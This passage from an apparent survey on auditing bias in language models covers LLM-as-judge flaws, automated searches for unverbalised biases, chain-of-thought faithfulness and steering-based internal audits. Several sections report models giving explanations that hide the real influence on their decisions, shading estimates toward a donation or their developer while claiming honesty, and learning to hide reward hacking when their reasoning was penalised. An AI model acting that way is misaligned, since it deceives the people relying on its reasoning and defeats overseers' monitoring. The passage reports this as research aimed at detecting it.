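There can be good reasons to favour an existing policy, since repealing it has drawbacks of its own. A preference for the word "no" could also contribute, because answering "no" to both turbine questions would reject a new policy and keep an existing one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate study in which models leaned towards "no" even when the question was logically equivalent to one that called for "yes". Asking "Should we keep it?" as often as "Should we repeal it?"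 would separate the two preferences.

### Text written by an AI

Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether each model favoured its own writing, since the five models that judged the descriptions had also written the AI ones. The models preferred AI text in general but showed little or no extra preference for their own. After adjusting for each writer's popularity and each judge's general preference for AI text, the preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would have detected a preference of 5 points 97% of the time.

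Newer models show a similar pattern in hiring. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 500 combinations of candidate and job. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The table shows how far each writer's letters raised the score above the evaluator's average when the evaluator also saw the CV. The last column is the difference between the other two.

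| Writer | Scored by itself | Average of all nine evaluators | Extra for its own letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.02 |

Much of the apparent self-preference is therefore a preference that the evaluators share. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own letters. These differences are small, but they can still keep people from getting interviews. When strong and weaker candidates used different models, up to about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the choice of model. Letters from two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop scored worst.

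*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports much larger figures, with models preferring résumés they wrote to human-written ones by 67% to 82%. That comparison combines any preference for a model's own text with the general preference for AI text.

Self-preference may be stronger when models judge factual answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the writers' names did not reduce the effect, which was about 8% smaller when the judges saw the names. One possible reason for the self-preference is that a model's answer reflects what it has learned about medicine, so it finds the same claims convincing when judging.

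A model that prefers its own wrong answer when judging may have failed to detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with one from a similarly capable model. If the judge prefers that answer just as often, the question was too hard for it, and the result is not evidence of self-preference.

### When a language model grades the audit

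Language models graded several of the political tests described earlier, and one also sorted the chatbots' policy advice in the Waterloo study. Using an LLM as a judge can hide a bias or create one. Suppose a model writes favourably in 60% of its answers about one party and 50% of its answers about the other. A judge that misclassifies one answer in ten at random would put these figures at 58% and 50%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 8. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores and the model writes more about one party, the audit may report a gap in quality that does not exist.

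Norman and colleagues measured position bias in about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. On one test, the judges' choices deviated from an even split between positions by 0.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19.2 points (Qwen 3 8B). Qwen 3 8B also scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, so an auditor who checked only whether it repeated its verdicts would have considered it excellent.

Agreement with people is a better check, but the usual percentage can flatter a judge. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

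**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).**

They attribute the difference between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But those figures would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. More likely, the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement across all pairs. The best judges did much better on questions with an objectively correct answer, where Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.88.

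Swapping the order removes position bias from an average, but many pairs still have no consistent winner. In the Guardian experiment, between 24% and 53% of forced choices changed when Zarei and colleagues swapped the summaries. Allowing the judge to answer "equal" did not reliably solve this by itself. When judges assessed one criterion at a time, such as coherence, allowing "equal" and having them write an analysis first cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. However, the judges then called more than half of the comparisons equal in both orders and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found position bias mostly in close comparisons. Bias audits produce many close comparisons because they compare answers to nearly identical requests.

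Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used three models as judges and found no strong sign that they favoured their own model families. The agreement between their combined verdicts and human graders had a kappa of 0.50, or 0.55 when some judges were given more weight. But a panel cannot cancel a bias that all its members share, such as the preference for AI-written text.

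Human checks can expose a preference that several judges share. Checking every answer is expensive, so *DIAL* (2026) corrects the judges for order effects and then calibrates them against a limited number of human comparisons. In a bias audit, people should grade a random sample from each group or political side, because a judge can be accurate overall and still be too generous to one of them. If the text allows it, the graders should not know which group an answer concerns. Human graders also tend to rate longer summaries higher, so a judge that agrees with them may still have a length bias. To test for this bias, the auditor has to compare answers of equal length.

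## Can tests find biases that nobody suspected and the model does not mention?

Automated searches can find some biases that no person thought to test for and that models leave out of their written reasoning. One search found that some models prefer loan applications written in formal or flawless English. But most of its other findings concerned gender and race, and it can test only the features that a language model proposes.

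The paired tests described so far check only the feature their designer chose. An auditor who swaps the names on loan applications learns nothing about how the model reacts to spelling mistakes, and an application has too many features to test them all by hand. Many models write step-by-step text before they answer, known as written reasoning or chain of thought. A reader can check this text for improper reasons without choosing a feature in advance, but will find only the reasons the model cites.

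The reasons a model gives for a decision can be misleading. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income implausibly high for a janitor, flagged possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own. One such pair could be due to chance, but across 1,490 pairs the model approved the version with the minority applicant 6 percentage points more often, and its reasoning almost never cited ethnicity.

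### How the automated search works

Arcuschin and colleagues built a search that needs only black-box access. They ran it on seven models that made yes-or-no decisions about 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. For each kind of decision, the search works as follows:

1. **Propose features.** Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each group. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and lists features that might sway a biased reader. It does not see any of the tested model's answers.
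2. **Write the pairs.** GPT-4.1-mini edits each application in two ways, once to add or strengthen the feature and once to remove or reverse it. GPT-5.2 then grades up to 100 pairs per feature, and the search discards the feature if fewer than 75% of them isolate it cleanly.
3. **Drop openly used features.** The tested model judges the original applications and explains its decisions. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of these explanations, the search drops that feature.
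4. **Test in stages.** The model judges both versions of 20 applications from each group. The search doubles that number at every further stage.
5. **Check the reasoning again.** GPT-5-mini reads the explanations for the discordant pairs, where the two decisions differed. The search drops the feature if the model cited it in more than 30% of these cases.

A feature that survives counts as an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions. It must change decisions, which means that one version wins significantly more of the discordant pairs by McNemar's test. The model must also rarely cite it as a reason:

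**discordant pairs in which an explanation cites the feature / all discordant pairs ≤ 30%.**

Merely repeating a detail from the application does not count as citing it, but dismissing the detail as irrelevant does. The 30% threshold is a matter of choice, but a slightly different one would have changed little, because only 8.2% of features had a citation rate between 20% and 40% at this step.

The search applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. Checking the results after every stage creates further chances of a false alarm, so the search also demands stronger evidence early on. If a result must reach z standard errors once the model has judged all the applications, it must reach z/√t when the model has judged only a share t of them. With 50 features, the final p-value must be below 0.05/50 = 0.001, which corresponds to 3.29 standard errors. Halfway through, the requirement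 is

**3.29 / √0.5 = 4.65 standard errors,**

a result that chance would produce about three times in a million. The search also gives up on a feature once it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, and the whole study cost about $5,000 in model fees, which many outside auditors could afford.

### What the search found

Across the seven models and three kinds of decision, the search reported 52 unverbalised biases. The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The table gives six examples, and its last column shows how often the model cited the feature when its decision changed.

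| Feature the model favoured | Decision | Model | Shift, points | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal tone | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female applicant | Admission | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Spanish ability | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Flawless English | Loan | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |

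Many of the 52 results come from testing the same bias in different ways, and 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion. For instance, four of Claude Sonnet 4's six results in hiring come from different ways of signalling gender. All the gender results favoured women, and all the results on race, ethnicity and religion favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks had already found the same preferences for women and Black candidates by hand, using the same résumés.

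Only six results concern features that earlier audits had not covered. Three models favoured flawless English in loan applications, two favoured a formal tone, and one favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish. Not all of these tests isolate the feature perfectly. In one pair meant to differ only in tone, the casual applicant wants a holiday to "just relax and have some great times" and the formal applicant wants one with the family, so a lender might react to the mention of family rather than the tone.

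The preference for Spanish could reflect a general preference for language skills or an association with an ethnic group. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore added Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German raised it by at most 2 points. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but the evidence is weak. Each test used only 200 pairs, no result passed the full procedure, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, which showed the original bias.

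A model's explanations often mention its largest preferences. In one hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the search excluded this result because 79% of the model's explanations cited English. In another, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and every explanation cited it. An auditor who wants to know everything that affects a model's decisions should therefore also keep the list of features that the search drops because the explanations cite them.

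Grok 4.1 Fast's answers were unusually explicit about race. In university admissions, 67.5% of its ordinary answers discussed whether the applicant belonged to a minority, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. One answer included a guess at an applicant's background, based on her first name, and the comment that it "adds diversity value". Of the 30 features that the search found had a hidden effect on at least one other model, only three had a hidden effect on Grok.

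Grok's openness explains only part of that difference. Of the other 27 features, the search dropped ten because Grok mentioned them and 17 because they had no significant effect on its decisions. The search would also miss a bias that Grok mentioned but falsely denied. In loan decisions, for example, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the search counts as a mention.

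### How far to trust the search

To test whether the search can find hidden biases, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions in 40 cases to approve or reject loans because of a particular feature and to keep that feature out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 biases (85%) and always got the direction right. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the feature. In another 40 cases, the instructions told the model to explain the bias openly, and the search correctly excluded all 40.

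The 85% probably overstates how well the search would do in practice. The model's instructions were to approve or reject every affected application, which is a far stronger bias than a shift of 3 or 4 points. The 20 features also came from the search's own list, so the experiment did not test whether the search would have generated them. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of decision.

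The choice of features is the main limitation. If o3 doesn't propose a feature, the search never tests it, although an auditor can add features by hand. The quality check then removed 235 of 556 candidates (42%), and in hiring it removed 65%. Many features are hard to change without changing others. When the editing model made a candidate look older or younger, it also changed the length and depth of the work history. To vary the prestige of a university, it replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a shorter degree from a community college. Discarding these pairs was correct, but it leaves the possible biases untested.

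A single run can also miss a real bias. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the search found a gender bias every time, preferences for good English and a formal tone four times, and a preference for minority applicants only twice. No two runs gave contradictory results. In a separate check, the researchers retested nine hiring features on the same model without stopping early. The five features that the search had not reported shifted decisions by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 points for the four it had reported in at least one model. A feature's absence from the search's results is therefore poor evidence that the feature has no effect.

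The strict correction makes small effects difficult to find. With 1,600 pairs, a threshold of 0.001 and discordant decisions in a fifth of the pairs, the detection floor is 4.6 points. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, since the correction excludes borderline results. That is a good reason to think the number of biases is too low, but the size of each reported effect may be overstated, because an effect near the detection floor is more likely to pass the test when chance has made it look larger.

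About a third of the reported effects have 95% intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. The formula for the intervals is probably the reason. The researchers used the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two versions of each application as if they came from unrelated groups of applicants. For Claude Sonnet 4's religious bias, this gives an interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points. The paired test gave a p-value of about one in a million, which corresponds to 4.9 standard errors. The standard error is therefore about 3.7/4.9 = 0.75 points, and the interval is

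**3.7 ± 1.96 × 0.75 = 2.2 to 5.2 points.**

The wide intervals are therefore a weak reason to doubt the results. False alarms should also be rare, because the correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% in each combination of model and decision. On average, at most about one of the 21 combinations should contain a false alarm.

### Other ways to search automatically

Some automated methods look for new wordings that bring out a bias. Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output but know how two outputs should relate. A paired name test is an example, because two applications that differ only in the name should get the same decision. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) asked six models 385 questions that compared social groups, then reworded each question in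 six ways, such as calling the question hypothetical or swapping the order of the groups.

The rewording produced 5% to 26% more biased answers. GPT-4o-mini at first declined to choose when asked whether men or women were lazier. It answered "I choose men" after the researchers put a sentence about degrading portrayals of both sexes before the question. The method shows that a model's refusal to stereotype can depend on the wording, but it does not find unsuspected features because the groups and qualities come from a fixed list.

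Other methods search for topics on which a model is unreliable. In *Can We Trust a Black-box LLM?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia's categories to identify neighbouring topics, assuming that a model biased on one topic is likely to be biased on its neighbours too. Several search programs start from different topics, question the model about them and use the answers to choose which neighbouring topic to test next. They share their results so that they do not test the same topic twice.

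Zhou and colleagues trained and tested this method on models they had deliberately biased, and they labelled all other topics as trustworthy by default. If a model already had a bias on one of those topics, detecting it would count as a mistake. Their definition of bias also depends on whether answers contain false information, so the method may miss answers that are accurate but one-sided.

An auditor can also start from the prompt, without naming any feature in advance. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replaced each word of a prompt with words of similar meaning and collected many answers to every version. A word matters if replacing it changes the answers more than they already vary when the original prompt is repeated. In one example, a person's name influenced a model's legal advice even though the name was irrelevant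 to the question.

Replacing each word of a prompt in turn and comparing the model's answers could reveal an influence that neither a person nor a model would have proposed. But if an auditor tries five replacements for each word of a 200-word prompt and collects 20 answers per replacement, the test requires 200 × 5 × 20 = 20,000 answers. It also shows only that a word matters in that prompt, so the auditor would still need a paired test on many applications to establish a systematic shift. The method may miss features spread over a whole text, such as its tone, because it changes only one word at a time.

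### How much does written reasoning reveal?

In 2023, before today's reasoning models, Turpin and colleagues showed that the order of the answer options or a person's demographic details could steer a model's answer without appearing in its written explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) describes this as an early demonstration that explanations can be unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect how the model reached its answer.

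Models trained to reason at length seemed to do better at first. Arcuschin and colleagues report that Chua and Evans (2025) inserted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and found that reasoning models acknowledged the hint's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. But acknowledgement can depend on the kind of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Betley and colleagues also note that recent models often ignore hints, which makes hints less useful as a test.

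The advantage of reasoning models did not appear when Arcuschin and colleagues tested ordinary features of loan applications instead of hints. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary assistant built on the same base model. The search excluded features that the models cited, which removed 97.0% of the significant features for the reasoning model and 97.2% for the assistant. Each model had three unverbalised biases. Both models therefore disclosed most of the features that affected their decisions, as one would expect when many of those features are financial. The few they left out concerned ethnicity, gender and tone.

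Duzan and Stickland measured how often a reader of a model's reasoning could detect the influence of an irrelevant detail. They gave seven reasoning models a task with and without a small detail, such as a remark that an airline had faced criticism over its labour practices. GPT-5 then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had affected the answer. This was easier than a real audit, because the researchers told GPT-5 exactly which detail to look for. The table shows how often GPT-5 detected the influence when a model's behaviour had changed.

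| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Passing mention, plus an instruction to stay on topic | Order to use the detail and hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | 16% | 5% | 62% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 57% | 25% | 68% |
| Choice of software library in coding | 93% | 57% | 94% |

The models revealed an influence more often when they were told to hide it than when it was incidental, probably because they discussed the instruction in their reasoning. Tests that use such instructions may therefore make written reasoning look more reliable than it is for everyday biases. Results also varied by task: the models nearly always discussed the detail in coding, while GPT-5 detected its influence in 46% of cases in the hiring ratings.

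The middle column matters most to employers and lenders, because they may well tell a model to focus on relevant facts. In the choices between two options, this instruction cut detection from 16% to 5% but hardly reduced the number of changed decisions. In the hiring ratings, detection fell from 46% to 9%. The instruction can therefore hide a bias without removing it. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgements, which matched those of human readers in 88% of the cases they checked. For the Claude models, GPT-5 also had only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic does not release the full text through its programming interface.

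Written reasoning reveals more when a model needs it to work out the answer. Duzan and Stickland hid the airline's misconduct behind a chain of companies, so the model had to trace the connections before it could react. Detection rose from 12% to 51% for the details they could rewrite this way. Most models needed a chain of six links before they wrote out the steps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15. As models become more capable, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, leaving auditors less to read.

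Reasoning can also contain false reassurance. In the giraffe-spot experiment by Betley and colleagues, the user would donate to a good cause if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. The model's summarised reasoning went from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, with repeated claims that the estimate was honest. A Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for the side of the threshold that helped the good cause. An auditor searching for mentions of the donation would find them in both cases, but only the Qwen model truthfully described how the donation influenced its estimate.

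Betley and colleagues found a more practical example in questions about investment. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI boom would collapse when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the company was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that it had affected the estimate. The GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer. The researchers designed most of their tests on Claude models first, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies, but they show that a disclosed conflict can still affect an answer.

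Training can make the problem worse if it penalises what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Terms related to reward hacking, which means gaming the score instead of doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the answers increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

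If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model discussed fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who penalised every mention of race in a hiring model's reasoning could get a similar result, although Google's experiment did not concern race or gender. The model might stop mentioning race but keep using it, and an auditor who read only the reasoning would conclude that the bias had gone.

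## Can a bias be measured inside the model?

Researchers with access to a model's weights have changed its internal representation of gender or race. These changes exposed a gender bias that a simple text test had missed, and they nearly eliminated some hiring gaps. But changing a model internally does not always show how it treats real applicants, so an auditor should confirm the result with ordinary text.

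### How a concept becomes a direction

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. If the points for texts about women tend to lie on one side and those for texts about men on the other, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a direction for gender. Usually no single number stands for gender, because the direction combines small differences in many numbers.

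Suppose activations had only two numbers, and texts about women averaged (3.5, 3) while texts about men averaged (0.5, −1). Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives a steering vector of (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text's projection measures how far it lies along that direction from a neutral reference point. If neutral texts average (2, 1) and the new text is at (7, 1), its projection is (7 − 2) × 0.6 + (1 − 1) × 0.8 = 3, which is on the female side of neutral.

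This simple method gives every text in a group the same weight. Cyberey and colleagues instead give more weight to texts that the model's output probabilities link strongly with one group. They compute a vector at each layer and use a separate set of texts to choose the best vector.

### Changing the activations instead of the words

Their audit has six steps. For a bank that uses a model to assess borrowers, it works as follows:

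1. **Describe the setting.** The model reads a customer's financial profile and answers "Good" or "Bad" credit risk.
2. **Set the requirement.** The answer should not depend on gender.
3. **Write the test texts.** The auditor turns customer records into prompts and sets the gender entry to "unknown".
4. **Extract the steering vector.** The texts for this step can come from elsewhere. For gender, they were sentences written by ChatGPT that contain gendered words and stereotypes.
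5. **Steer the model.** The auditor moves the activations to a neutral point and then towards "male" or "female".
6. **Check the requirement.** The auditor measures how much the answer changed and compares this with a limit for what counts as negligible.

The formula for the fifth step is

**h′ = h − ρu + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · u.**

Here h is the original activation, h₀ is the average for neutral texts, u is the unit direction and ρ is the projection. Subtracting ρu removes any gender signal the text already carried along this direction. The vector v is u rescaled to the model's normal range, and λ sets how far to move along it, from −1 (male) to +1 (female). In the two-number example, the neutral point is (7, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.2, −1.4). If v is twice as long as u, setting λ to 0.5 moves the activation to (5.8, −0.6).

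The sensitivity score is the rate at which the output changes as the activation leaves the neutral point:

**S = [f(h° + λv) − f(h°)] / λ, as λ approaches 0.**

In this formula, h° is the activation at the neutral point and f is the rest of the model, which turns the activation into a decision. In practice, Cyberey and colleagues run the model at 11 values of λ, fit a straight line to the results and use its slope as the score. If the rate of "Bad" answers falls steadily from 42% at λ = −1 to 32% at λ = +1, the score is −5 points.

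### Where the text test found little

Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks. They used three general models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and added a specialist model for law, finance or medicine where one fitted the task.

| Task | Input | Outcome measured | Concept steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | A defendant's words, in African American or mainstream White English | Conviction, death sentence | Race |
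| Credit | 1,000 profiles of German bank customers | "Bad" credit risk | Gender |
| University admission | Grades, activities, references and a first name | Admission | Both |
| Medicine | Exam questions about a patient | Correct answer | Both |

In admissions and medicine, most models showed a bias of less than 1 point by either method, which suggests that steering does not find bias everywhere. The two methods differed more on credit. When the profile stated the customer's gender, Llama 3.1 classified women as a bad risk only 0.69 points less often than men, but the sensitivity score was −5.11. The text test measures the whole gap between men and women, while the score measures the change per unit of λ, so the two figures are on different scales. Still, the score showed that the decision depended on gender, when the text test had suggested that it hardly did.

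The court results are harder to interpret. The table shows the bias in conviction rates in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning more convictions for Black defendants. The text tests signalled race through dialect or an explicit statement. One steering vector came from dialect samples, and the other came from texts in which people wrote as themselves or as a member of another race.

| Model | Text: dialect | Text: stated race | Steering: dialect vector | Steering: identity vector |
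|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues stress that the two steering vectors agree on the direction of the bias, while the text tests can disagree. But when the text stated the defendant's race, every model convicted Black defendants less often, which contradicts both vectors. A court that included race in the file would see that pattern regardless of the steering score. The sign of a steering score is also more reliable than its size. Saul-7B's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the other vector, probably because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

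### Two checks on the credit result

To test whether the hidden gender bias could affect real text, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the gender entry in the credit profiles with first names. They measured how feminine each name was by the share of girls among babies given that name in US birth records. More feminine names lay further along the model's gender direction (correlations of 0.70 to 0.82), so the direction carries information about gender.

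With the most strongly gendered names, Llama 3.1 classified women as a bad risk 4.26 points less often than men, close to the steering score. The finance model Fin-Llama3 had appeared slightly biased against women when the profile stated gender (+1.10), but it favored women when tested with names (−1.84), as it had under steering (−3.66). This is good evidence that steering had detected a real bias. But Llama's gap shrank to 1.26 points when the test included all names that were more than 90% male or female, so the larger figure may apply to few customers. The name test also used only text, so an outsider who had tried those names could have found the bias without the model's weights.

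The other check asked whether steering had disturbed the model's use of legitimate information. A first-order Sobol' index gives the share of the variation in an output that one input explains by itself:

**Sᵢ = variance of the average output at each value of input i / total variance of the output.**

Steering barely changed how much the listed financial facts influenced the models. Across the four models, it changed the indices of the five most important inputs by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. For Llama 3.1, the index for credit history was 0.33 before steering and 0.34 afterwards. This check cannot detect an unlisted trait, such as gentleness, that the vector may have picked up from stereotyped sentences.

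### Could any real text produce the same state?

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that adding a steering vector almost always puts a model in an internal state that no prompt could produce exactly. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so the activations they produce are separate points with gaps between them. If a vector is added to one of these points, the result will almost certainly fall in a gap. A decision the model makes in that state therefore does not show that it would make the same decision in any real application.

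The theorem concerns exact matches. A state very close to a natural one may well lead to the same decision, and Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close steered states come to natural ones. Distance matters because a model never had to process activations far from natural ones during training. Natural activations can also follow a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along that curve gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. Cyberey and colleagues steer in a straight line but stay within the model's usual range, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

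The problem is more serious in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers that does not represent the Bank's views. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27% of those with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. The researchers then took 32 approved applications with White names and pushed the model's activations towards the average for Black names. At the highest strength, almost all the approvals became rejections. Pushing in the opposite direction had far less effect.

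That strength was 40 times the average difference between the two groups of names, and the lowest they tried was five times. At its natural size, the difference had almost no effect on approvals. The experiment shows that the model could use race against applicants, but the paired test is better evidence of what the model does with ordinary applications.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from two sets of names of the same race, and these reversed far fewer decisions. But those vectors were much shorter, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. The control does not rule out that any push as large as the original would cause rejections.

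They also looked for ordinary text that would bring out the bias. Another model rewrote the lender's instructions, and with the most effective version, approval rates were 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names. That version didn't mention race but told the model to consider the applicant's name as a sign of "social credibility". This result is evidence that a lender's wording can activate a dormant bias, though the gap was only 1.8 points in a less successful run.

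### Removing a direction to close a hiring gap

A stronger design starts with a gap in ordinary decisions and tests whether removing the internal direction closes it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used real IT résumés with different names and pronouns. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, worded in one of four ways. With a simple prompt, the four open models tested had gaps of less than 2 points.

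The gaps grew when the prompts included realistic context, such as the company's name, the job's location and the company's description of its culture. With a description from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the passages on diversity from that description made little difference. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates and women.

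Asking the commercial models to reason briefly first eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 résumés, but none of its explanations for them cited race or gender. For example, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable government experience, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing in part that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

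Karvonen and Marks then removed the race and gender directions from the open models. They found each direction by comparing average activations in a separate set of invented scenarios, and took the midpoint between the two groups as neutral. At every layer and token, they changed the activation by

**h′ = h − Σ (h · u − b)u,**

where u is the direction for race or gender, b is the neutral value along it, and Σ means that they made the correction for both. This is the same move to a neutral point as in the audit of credit decisions, without the steering that follows.

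The remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The correction also worked when the only cue was membership of a college alumni network. Without the correction, models favoured candidates linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Directions learned from one kind of text reduced a bias triggered by another, which suggests that they represent more than particular names.

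The cost varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates below are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, points | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

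Correcting bias cannot explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. If the model had a racial gap and a gender gap of 12 points each, the most favoured group would be 12 points above the average, so raising everyone to that group's level would add only 12 points. The intervention must also have made the model more lenient in general. With simple prompts, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points, so an employer would need to check for this side effect with its own prompts.

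### What else does a direction contain?

A direction that separates Black from White patients may also carry information about illness, poverty or violence. Researchers can look for such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. They label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

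In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied autoencoders with about 16,000 features to two Gemma 2 models. They looked for the features that best predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. The best one responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. The method is useful because it found these associations without anyone having to suspect them beforehand.

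When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened this feature, the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never mentioned race. But the feature also responded to violence, so strengthening it may have made patients seem violent as well as Black, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

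Removing the feature helped in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. But when the models assessed patient notes or decided on pain relief, removing all the race-related features had no effect on the racial gap in three of five tests and only a slight effect in the other two. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks, in which case removing it completely could also remove medical information.

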